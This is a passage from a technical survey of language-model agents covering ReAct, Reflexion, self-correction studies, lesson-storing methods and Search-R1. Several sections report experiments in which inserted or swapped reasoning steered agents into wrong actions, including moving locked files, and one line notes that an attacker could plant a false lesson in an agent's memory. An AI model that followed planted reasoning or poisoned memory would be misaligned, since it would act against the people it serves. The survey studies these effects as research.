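Searching led the model to make up far fewer facts but introduced other errors. The model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected this happened because they always had the model choose its most probable next token. A useless search result could also disrupt the reasoning that followed.

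ReAct's zero rate of invented facts applies only to its failures. Among correct answers, 6% of ReAct's trajectories and 14% of reasoning-only trajectories contained invented facts or reasoning. The percentages are rough because each comes from 50 trajectories, but the gap in invented facts among the failures is too large to be due to chance.

### Training smaller models on trajectories

When smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, were prompted, ReAct was the worst of four methods, apparently because a few examples were not enough to teach both reasoning and acting. Yao and colleagues then collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers and trained the smaller models to reproduce them.

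After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model. Training on answers or on reasoning alone helped much less. Yao and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to memorise facts, some possibly invented, whereas training on ReAct trajectories teaches it how to look facts up.

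Selecting trajectories by their final answers doesn't remove all those with invented facts or reasoning. If the 6% rate from the hand-labelled sample held, the 3,000 would have included about 180 of them.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on reasoning. A model trained on a stronger model's trajectories completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, but only 33.6% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data. It completed even fewer, 31.0%, when they cut off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought.

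### Results on household tasks and shopping

ALFWorld is a text game set in simulated houses, with six types of task. The agent receives a goal, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and types commands to move around, open things and pick up objects. Some houses have more than 50 locations, and a task can take an expert agent more than 50 steps, so the agent needs to remember what it has searched and what it still has to do.

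For each task type, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories with sparse thoughts. They made six prompts, one for each ordered pair of these trajectories, and tested every prompt on 134 new games. The acting-only agent had the same examples without the thoughts. They also compared ReAct with BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type.

| Agent | Best run (%) | Average (%) |
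|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71 | 57 |
| ReAct with feedback-only thoughts | 53 | 48 |
| Acting alone | 45 | not reported |
| BUTLER | 37 | not reported |

The paper's abstract reports that ReAct beat imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, which is the difference between ReAct's best run and BUTLER's. ReAct's average was 20 points above BUTLER's best, which is still a large margin for a prompt with two examples. Even ReAct's worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best runs of BUTLER and the acting-only agent.

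The size of ReAct's gain also depends on the baseline. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention that GPT-2, a much smaller model, did far better than BUTLER after being fine-tuned on 3,553 tasks. They left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all six task types together.

The comparison with acting alone is a better test of the thoughts' effect, because both agents had the same examples. Across the six prompts, ReAct's success rate was 33% to 90% higher in relative terms, with an average gain of 62%. Without thoughts, the agent often failed to divide the goal into smaller steps or lost track of where things were.

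The feedback-only version tested which kinds of thought the agent needed. It imitated Inner Monologue, an earlier system for controlling robots, by restricting thoughts to the overall goal and the current subgoal. The agent could no longer write that it had completed a subgoal, work out the next one, or reason that a lamp is likely to be on a desk. Its best run fell to 53%, although it did better than ordinary ReAct on cleaning tasks (68% to 58%). It often misjudged whether it had finished a step. The experiment removed several kinds of thought and also made the remaining ones more frequent, so it can't show which change lowered the score.

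WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. The agent searches, clicks through pages and buys a product, and it succeeds only if the product meets every requirement. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for acting without written reasoning and 29.1% for an agent trained by imitation. Human experts reached 59.6%, and they looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

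Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and got 78.4% on ALFWorld. This was higher than PaLM's score, so the prompt also worked on another model. However, they gave no acting-only score for GPT-3, so it is unclear how much the thoughts contributed.

### The dispute over why ReAct works

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that the thoughts contribute very little to ReAct's performance. In their view, ReAct works because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the task, so the model can copy their pattern. They tested this on ALFWorld by changing either the thoughts or the examples while keeping everything else the same.

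They changed the thoughts in several ways. One version gathered them into a single plan at the start of each example. A "placebo" version replaced them with a sentence telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another added failed actions to the examples.

The researchers also changed the examples, and in the harshest test both came from a different type of task. For instance, an agent told to put an object somewhere saw two examples of examining an object. The house rules and most of the commands were the same, so the researchers expected that a model that could reason would still manage the task.

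The same team published an extended version a year later, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, which added WebShop, more models and the acting-only comparison. These are some of its ALFWorld success rates, in percent:

| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | One plan at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
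| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The examples mattered a great deal. Every model's score fell below 7% when both examples came from another type of task. GPT-3.5 Instruct solved 52% of tasks that involved putting one object somewhere, but only 9% of tasks that involved moving two objects when its examples showed only one. Changing names in the examples, such as "microwave" to "oven", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6% but made little difference to GPT-3.5 Instruct. Part of the drop may have occurred because the game kept its original names, so an agent that copied "oven" from an example would have typed a command the game did not recognise.

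This result limits the claim by Yao and colleagues that ReAct is robust to the choice of prompt. Their six prompts all used examples of the same type as the task, and success still ranged from 48% to 71%. Replacing one matching example with another is a much milder test than removing all the matching examples. A developer who can foresee the types of task can include an example of each. When Verma and colleagues did this, the scores stayed close to those of ordinary ReAct. *DICE* (2025) selects examples separately for each step, and reports that this improved existing agents on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

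However, something about the thoughts must account for the original gap between ReAct and acting alone, because both PaLM agents had the same examples and the one with thoughts did much better. Similarity between the examples and the task could explain only why both agents worked at all.

The acting-only results are therefore the best evidence that written thoughts don't help, but they are mixed. GPT-4 solved 42 of 60 tasks without thoughts and 16 with them, a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did modestly better with thoughts, which helped Claude solve eight more of the 60 tasks.

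The changes to the thoughts are also harder to interpret than the team suggests. A single plan at the start is still written reasoning, so its success with the OpenAI models casts doubt on alternating thoughts with actions, not on reasoning before acting. A single plan also suits ALFWorld, where the general plan rarely needs to change, better than it suits a HotpotQA question whose second search depends on the first. The placebo made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it cut Claude 3 Opus's score almost in half.

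Some of the weak scores may come from formatting. GPT-4o scored zero on every version of ALFWorld because it put explanations before its commands, so the game could not read the commands. Bhambri and colleagues kept the strict format so that all the models faced the same conditions, which is fair for a comparison, but a developer would probably fix the program that reads the commands. Even with GPT-3.5 Instruct, which could follow the format, 40% of thoughts came immediately before an invalid action.

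The WebShop results add little evidence. No model scored above 9% with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40.0%, and GPT-4's scores of 8% for acting alone and 4% for ReAct differ by two tasks out of 50. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly chosen instructions were less similar to the example. But Yao and colleagues also used a single example for hundreds of different instructions, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. Neither version of the critique tested HotpotQA or FEVER.

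### Tests on newer models

ReAct is still a common baseline. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), for example, compares it with trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop. But ReAct prompts today often differ from the 2022 version. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) calls for exactly one thought and one action at each step, and uses the same wording for general questions and software repairs. For ALFWorld, the prompt in *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) lists the currently valid commands, with an instruction to reason before choosing one.

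Neither prompt relies on a worked example that resembles the task, so the 2024 critique's main finding applies less directly to current agents. This doesn't refute the critique, because current models may have learned in training what the examples used to show them, just as some now learn to search.

Many developers have also replaced typed commands with the structured tool calls that model providers now support. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) builds its ReAct agents this way, separating the visible reasoning from the tool call in the output. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) runs models in both formats. Structured calls should prevent the kind of failure that led to GPT-4o's score of zero, because the harness no longer has to find a command in the middle of an explanation.

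There is fairly strong evidence that reasoning helps recent agents in some settings. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on simple video games, with and without their earlier reasoning in the context. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels with it and 18% without it, and Qwen3.5-397B solved 55% with it and 19% without it. The paper's ranges imply that at least one model did better without it, because the weakest model solved 11% of levels with its earlier reasoning and every model solved at least 13% without it. The paper nevertheless describes a uniform collapse when the earlier reasoning is removed.

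The benefit was smaller on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) found that removing the agent's private space for thinking lowered its score by about 6 points. The experiment could not separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of having a separate place to write it.

Other experiments found no benefit from written reasoning. *ReCAP* (2025) reports that an agent in a long cooking task succeeded about as often without written thoughts, provided it still broke the task into subtasks. In ALFWorld, agents did much of this breakdown in their thoughts, so a plain list of subtasks may be an adequate substitute. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), where models with tools judged other agents' work, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with thinking turned on.

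Small changes to an agent's reasoning can also have erratic effects, so any one of these experiments is hard to interpret. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting a random 10% of the reasoning cut the total text the agent processed by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%. A missing phrase can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different observation and so changes the rest of the trajectory.

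The evidence that thoughts can steer actions is clearer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models tasks in which they had to move files but leave locked ones alone. Neither model moved a locked file in the main test when using its own reasoning. The paper then replaced that reasoning with text written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104, even though the file's locked status was still in the context.

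*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar effect by giving a model the start of its reasoning from a different decision. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that fitted that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the one it had originally chosen for the task.

A wrong thought can reduce an agent's accuracy much more than a missing one. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested models on choosing between two actions in 400 ALFWorld situations. After training to judge actions, one model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% with none. Its accuracy fell to 50.75% when the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action. Before that training, the same model followed the bad argument 81.75% of the time. Because thoughts influence actions, a person can also correct an agent by editing its thoughts,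 and it is useful for a safety check to examine them before the next action runs.

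## Reflexion: written lessons carried from one attempt to the next

Reflexion lets a language-model agent retry a failed task with written advice from its earlier attempts. After a failure, a model writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do differently, and the harness adds the note to the context of the next attempt. The model's parameters do not change.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Reflexion* and tested it on household tasks, question answering, shopping and programming. The design raised scores on most of these. Other researchers have since argued that models are poor at correcting themselves unless something external shows that they were wrong.

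### The loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor works on the task, the evaluator judges the result, and a reflection model writes the note. The actor and the reflection model are language models, while the evaluator can be another model or a few lines of code. Attempt number $k$ goes like this:

1. The actor tries the task with the current memory, $mem_k$, in its context. This produces a trajectory, $\tau_k$.
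2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, $r_k = M_e(\tau_k)$. The score is often just pass or fail, and a pass ends the loop.
3. After a fail, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a reflection, $sr_k$.
4. The harness adds $sr_k$ to the memory. If the memory now exceeds its limit, usually one to three reflections, the harness drops the oldest.
5. The harness resets the environment to its starting state, and the actor begins again.

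The actor can be a ReAct agent, so one design fits inside the other. At step $t$ of attempt $k$, the agent's context is then

$(mem_k, o_1, a_1, ..., a_{t-1}, o_t)$

plus any thoughts it has written. The harness clears everything except the reflections before the next attempt.

A failed attempt may contain thirty actions, and a score of "fail" doesn't show which one was the mistake. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters in response to scores, usually needs many attempts to identify it. Reflexion instead has a model read the transcript and name the mistake. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on how well the model can evaluate its own work and has no formal guarantee of success.

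### A mug and a desk lamp

In one ALFWorld game, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, it searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where the game listed a mug, a lamp and several other objects. It took the mug, thought that it next had to find a lamp, and went looking for one elsewhere, although there was one on desk 1. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

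In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

The diagnosis in this reflection looks wrong. The order can't have been the problem, because the successful attempt also took the mug first. The first attempt failed because the agent overlooked the lamp on desk 1 and then hallucinated one on desk 2. The reflection probably helped by giving the lamp's location, which the reflection model copied from the failed trajectory. A reflection can therefore lead to success without explaining the failure correctly.

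The location also helped only because the reset put everything back where it had been. In another house, the same note might send the agent to the wrong desk.

### Results over repeated attempts

For ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues used GPT-3 as a ReAct agent, with the same worked examples as Yao and colleagues. The game signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so they used two alternative evaluators to detect failures. One was a rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. The other was a language model that classified the attempt.

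With the simple rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks (97%) over 12 rounds of retries. A ReAct agent that also got resets and retries but wrote no reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round and finished about 22 percentage points lower. The 71% that ReAct reached in 2022 is not comparable, because it allowed only one attempt per task, while here a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

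On HotpotQA, the evaluator checked whether each answer exactly matched the reference answer. The agent kept retrying a question until it succeeded or failed three times in a row. Shinn and colleagues tested one agent that had to search Wikipedia and another that received the right passages and only had to reason about them. These are the percentages of correct answers on 100 questions:

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion | Reasoning from the right passages | The same with Reflexion |
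|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5 family) | 30 | 55 | 60 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 39 | 51 | 68 | 80 |

Without reflections, the agents reportedly never solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first, even though the sampling settings let their answers vary. This is a surprisingly poor result for retries, but it suggests that the reflections helped. In another test, the reasoning agent's context included the transcript of its last attempt, with or without a written reflection. Adding the reflection improved the score by 8 points, so the benefit did not come only from the transcript.

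Reflexion did not help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They suggest WebShop requires more varied exploration than the other tasks. An ALFWorld agent can see which actions are possible, but a WebShop agent has to think of a different search, and the shop's search engine may handle ambiguous wording badly.

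Reflexion did not help a weak model either. StarChat-beta, an open model, averaged 26% on a programming test over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can write useful corrections. Among the models that did benefit, however, the stronger one did not always gain more. On HotpotQA, Reflexion raised a ReAct agent's score by 25 points with text-davinci-003 and by 12 with GPT-4.

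### Programs and self-written tests

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems. Each problem describes a function, the model writes the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. A Reflexion agent that used the hidden tests as its evaluator would be cheating, so the model wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem. If its program failed any of them, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. It then submitted one final program to be run against the hidden tests.

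The original problems are in Python, and Shinn and colleagues also translated some into Rust, whose compiler gives detailed error messages. All figures below are percentages for GPT-4. The last two columns show how often the model's own tests gave the wrong result.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Programs that passed its tests but were wrong | Programs that failed its tests but were right |
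|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |

The 91% on HumanEval was a record at the time, but on MBPP in Python the agent did worse than GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues blame false passes, in which a wrong program passes the model's own tests and the loop ends. Of the MBPP programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Passing was therefore weak evidence on MBPP, because a program that passed had about an 84% chance of being right, while GPT-4 was right 80% of the time without any tests.

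False passes can explain why Reflexion didn't improve on GPT-4's MBPP score, but probably not why it scored three points lower. If the first draft passes, the agent submits much the same program that GPT-4 would have submitted alone. Unless the drop is partly chance, the agent must have broken some working programs. Faulty tests can cause this, because a failed test prompts the agent to change a program even if it works. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% actually worked.

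MBPP in Rust had the same rate of false passes, but Reflexion still gained 4.5 points. GPT-4's first drafts were worse in Rust, so the loop had more errors to fix and fewer working programs to break.

Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell which programs already worked and kept editing them. With tests but no reflections, the score stayed at 60%. The tests caught errors, but the agent's fixes did not address them. With both, the score rose to 68%.

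This suggests that the agent needs both a way to detect errors and a written explanation of them. The evidence is weak, though, because each eight-point gap is a difference of only four problems.

### Why a retry needs a reset

In these experiments, unlike in many real tasks, a failed attempt had no lasting effects. The harness could reset the ALFWorld house, a search did not alter Wikipedia, and the agent could throw away a broken program.

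Suppose the small firm's office assistant emails a payment reminder to a customer whose invoice is unpaid but not yet due. The employee notices and marks the attempt as a failure. The assistant then writes a sensible reflection that it should compare each due date with today's date, because an unpaid invoice may not be late. On the second attempt, it finds Marlow Joinery and sends the right reminder. But the harness cannot undo the first email, so the first customer has still been asked for money before it was due.

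An evaluator's mistake also does more damage when the environment can't be reset between attempts. If the first email went to Marlow but the evaluator recorded a failure, the retry would send him or her a second reminder. In the programming experiments, a false failure could at worst spoil one program.

The firm could limit retries to steps that are safe to repeat. The assistant could search the database and draft the email several times, and the harness would send only a draft that the evaluator had passed. Alternatively, the assistant could practise on a copy of the database with a mail tool that stores messages without sending them. In both cases, the evaluator would have to judge the work before anyone had seen its real effects. A practice run would not reveal, for example, that emails to Marlow's address bounce.

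### The dispute over self-correction

In the HotpotQA experiments, the evaluator also had the correct answer. It told the agent when it was wrong, without revealing that answer. Users couldn't usually give this feedback, because they'd have little reason to ask a question they could already answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much this mattered. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version, the harness checked each answer against the reference and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The tests included the same 100 HotpotQA questions, school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The scores are in percent:

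| Model and test | First answer | Retries with the reference answer | One review without it | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

When the harness uses the reference answer, it prevents the model from changing a right answer, so the score can't fall. Even random guessing would improve a multiple-choice score under this rule. Without the reference answer, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

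Some of the drop in accuracy came from the instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer may push it towards another plausible option, which would help explain the collapse on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 Turbo's first answers scored 91.5% on GSM8K. When they tried three wordings of the instructions, its score after one review ranged from 88% to 91%.

This criticism applies directly to Reflexion's HotpotQA results but doesn't fully explain them, because the comparison agents in *Reflexion* could also retry and did not improve. The criticism applies much less to the programming results, since the agent wrote its own tests and ran its code against them.

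Huang and colleagues also object to comparing a method that uses several answers with one that uses a single answer. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The comparison between Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval and GPT-4's score has a similar weakness, because GPT-4 alone got only one try at each problem. The Rust experiment partly addresses this, since the agent that had tests and retries but no reflections did not improve.

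### Studies of newer models

Many newer models reflect without a Reflexion loop. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 responses from each model. They used another language model to find each possible answer in a response, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of the answers this second model picked out.

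More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because it includes reflections that confirmed right answers. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that the checking achieved little for the computation it used. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful.

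Kang and colleagues found that reflections were more useful as training material. They trained two small models on responses cut off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. The models trained on responses with six answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on responses with one. Nearly all of this gain came from more correct first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction afterwards.

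Maths problems are easy to check because they have one right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a more open task. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

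Each model had to supply four items at a time, either invented or found among existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three language models judged the results, and an item failed if any of them found a fault. The original model then explained why an item had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again. Weatherhead and colleagues compared three forms of this advice with a plain retry.

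The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first, but chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few faults, such as copying an existing test item, were so common. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, although written explanations did somewhat better on average. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from having another try.

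A model can state a rule and still break it. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a puzzle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that the puzzle was not part of the test. After reflecting, the model gave the same justification and proposed the same puzzle again.

Human checkers agreed only moderately with the model judges, so the judging was not very precise. The models were also told which items had failed, so the experiment did not test whether they could notice their own mistakes. The result suggests that telling a model it failed may not be enough if it can't work out which rule it broke.

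### Comparing models with people

Unlike people, models do not often improve their work by looking at it again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two-step task. Both groups first answered a question, then saw an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and chose whether to change it. One set of questions asked which of four explanations best matched an answer to a maths problem, and another asked for a film review's rating from 1 to 10.

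When people reviewed the maths answers, their average score rose from 83% to 88%. The scores of five models changed by between -1.4 and +0.5 points. On film reviews, the average person's mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the true rating) fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's rose. Claude 3.5's rose most, from 1.59 to 2.06. Newer models also scored lower on the maths task, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

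The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People's first ratings of the reviews were much worse than the models', so they had more room to improve, and revising only brought them to about the models' level. The instructions also presented the earlier answer as another person's and asked the model to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues instead told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and their ratings got only slightly worse.

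Tao and colleagues explain the results in terms of information. They ran each model ten times to estimate $p_1$, the probability that its first answer is right, and $p_2$, the probability after revision. The information gained is then

$\Delta I = \log_2 p_2 - \log_2 p_1$

If a model is right in five of ten runs at first and in four of ten after revising, the gain is $\log_2(0.4/0.5)$, about -0.32 bits. On the maths questions, the gain was close to zero. The paper's explanation is that a model rereading its own answer gets no new information about the correct answer, so revising is much like answering again from scratch.

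This is too strong as a general rule. Checking a long calculation adds no outside information either, but it can still reveal a slip. Models sometimes correct themselves this way, as the small gains on maths problems in *First Try Matters* show. On a set of questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% after reflecting and 53.0% when answering afresh, a significant difference, although the paper's text denies that any model improved significantly. The evidence supports the weaker claim that self-review usually adds little and sometimes does harm.

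### What an outside signal adds

Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each of their maths answers was right or wrong, without revealing the right one. The scores are in percent:

| Model | First answer | After reviewing it alone | After learning if it was right | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
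| Claude 3.5 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 |

All of them improved, as did DeepSeek-R1, the fifth model. Part of the gain came from keeping right answers, since the models retained at least 97% of them once these were identified as right. Correcting wrong answers was harder. With four choices, ruling out a wrong first answer and guessing among the other three would succeed 33.3% of the time. Mistral and Llama did worse than this, GPT-4o matched it, and only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) beat it.

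Knowing that an answer is wrong therefore gives a model limited help in finding the right one. A failed software test or an error message can help more, because it shows where the program went wrong. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe such outside evidence as a way to avoid the circularity of a model criticising its own work. They warn that a model can still misread accurate feedback and blame the wrong part of its program. In the mug-and-lamp example, the model made this kind of mistake when it responded to a correct report of failure with a doubtful explanation.

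These results are more consistent with Reflexion's own than the dispute might suggest. Reflexion improved programs when the model's tests were reliable and made them worse in the Rust experiment when there were no tests. The value of a written lesson therefore depends heavily on the evidence available to the model that writes it.

### Later methods that keep written lessons

In Reflexion's experiments, the agent used its notes to retry the same task. Later methods are designed to produce lessons that also help with new tasks. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from both successful and failed attempts. For example, a lesson to compare due dates with today's date would help the firm's assistant with every future reminder, unlike a note about where to find one customer's invoice.

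*GEPA* (2025) uses written reflection to improve an agent's standing instructions. It runs the agent, has a model diagnose problems in the trajectories, and proposes and tests changes to the instructions. It keeps several strong versions and combines their lessons, since the best version for one kind of problem may not be the best for another. The paper reports that this beat a leading automatic method for writing prompts and a form of reinforcement learning that used 24,000 attempts. Because GEPA tests each change before adopting it, it is less likely than a simple list of notes to keep a lesson that sounds plausible but doesn't help.

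As notes accumulate, the harness has to keep them from taking up too much of the context. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model rewrote its whole memory after each task. At one step, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory.

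Their own method, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries in a "playbook". One model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into short additions. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates, so no model can erase everything in one rewrite. Each entry has an identifier and separate counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful.

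Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.6% over strong alternatives on tasks in simulated apps such as email. On these tasks, ACE could also learn from the results of running its code, without reference answers. The counters are not fully independent, because the agent that uses an entry also decides whether it helped. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles in the experiments.

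The best length for such notes is unsettled. ACE favours detailed playbooks and relies on the model to pick out what is relevant, while GEPA presents short prompts as an advantage. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids fixing a length by letting an agent revise the method for building the context as well as the context itself. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The paper reports reaching a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

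Tayal and colleagues point out that a bad lesson kept in this way can spread mistakes to later tasks, a good one can go out of date, and an attacker may be able to plant a false one.

Other researchers train the model itself to reflect. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, note that in Reflexion the model that failed also writes the critique, so it will rarely question a tool result that looks normal but is wrong. They built 557 simulated environments with occasional tool errors, ran nine models in them and extracted lessons by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. For part of the training data, they restored a failed attempt to the moment just before its first error, added the relevant lesson and let the model continue. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, and removed the lesson from them before training.

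The trained model can then use what it has learned without a note in its context. Like Reflexion's experiments, the training still needs a way to restore the environment and a reliable check on the result. The firm could read and delete a mistaken note about Marlow Joinery, but not a mistaken habit in the model's parameters.

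## Search-R1 and coding agents: retrieval as an action the model chooses

In many current systems, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the defining feature of agentic retrieval, because in older systems a program fixes the order of the steps in advance. ReAct agents already chose their own searches in 2022, but they relied on a few examples in the prompt to show them how. Search-R1, a training method from 2025, teaches this behavior by updating the model's parameters. Coding agents use a similar loop on live files and also use tests and notes.

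### How Search-R1 works

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small open-weight models to search while they reason. The prompt contains no worked examples of a search. It tells the model to reason each time it gets new information, and to put search queries and the final answer between text markers. An attempt goes like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning until it completes a query or an answer.
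2. If it has written a query, the harness pauses the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the context.
3. The model carries on from there, and can search again.
4. If it has written neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a sentence, worded as the model's own, admitting the mistake and promising to rethink.
5. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

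This is much the same loop as ReAct with a single tool. The difference is that the model learns through reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Yao and colleagues had trained their smaller models to copy 3,000 successful trajectories, whereas Search-R1 needs only questions and their correct answers. The training objective is

$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x;R)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}[\pi_\theta(y|x;R) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y|x;R)]$

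Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $x$ is a question from the training set $D$, $R$ is the search engine, and $y$ is the whole attempt, including the retrieved passages. The first term is the model's average reward, where $r$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{ref}$. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two models' behaviour differs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

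Search-R1's reward depends only on the answer, so nobody has to judge the reasoning or the queries. Lewis and colleagues also used correct answers to train their 2020 design, but they trained the retriever's query encoder as well as the generator. In Search-R1, the retriever stays fixed and the model learns to write better queries for it. The model also began to search more often during training.

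### Why the loss excludes retrieved text

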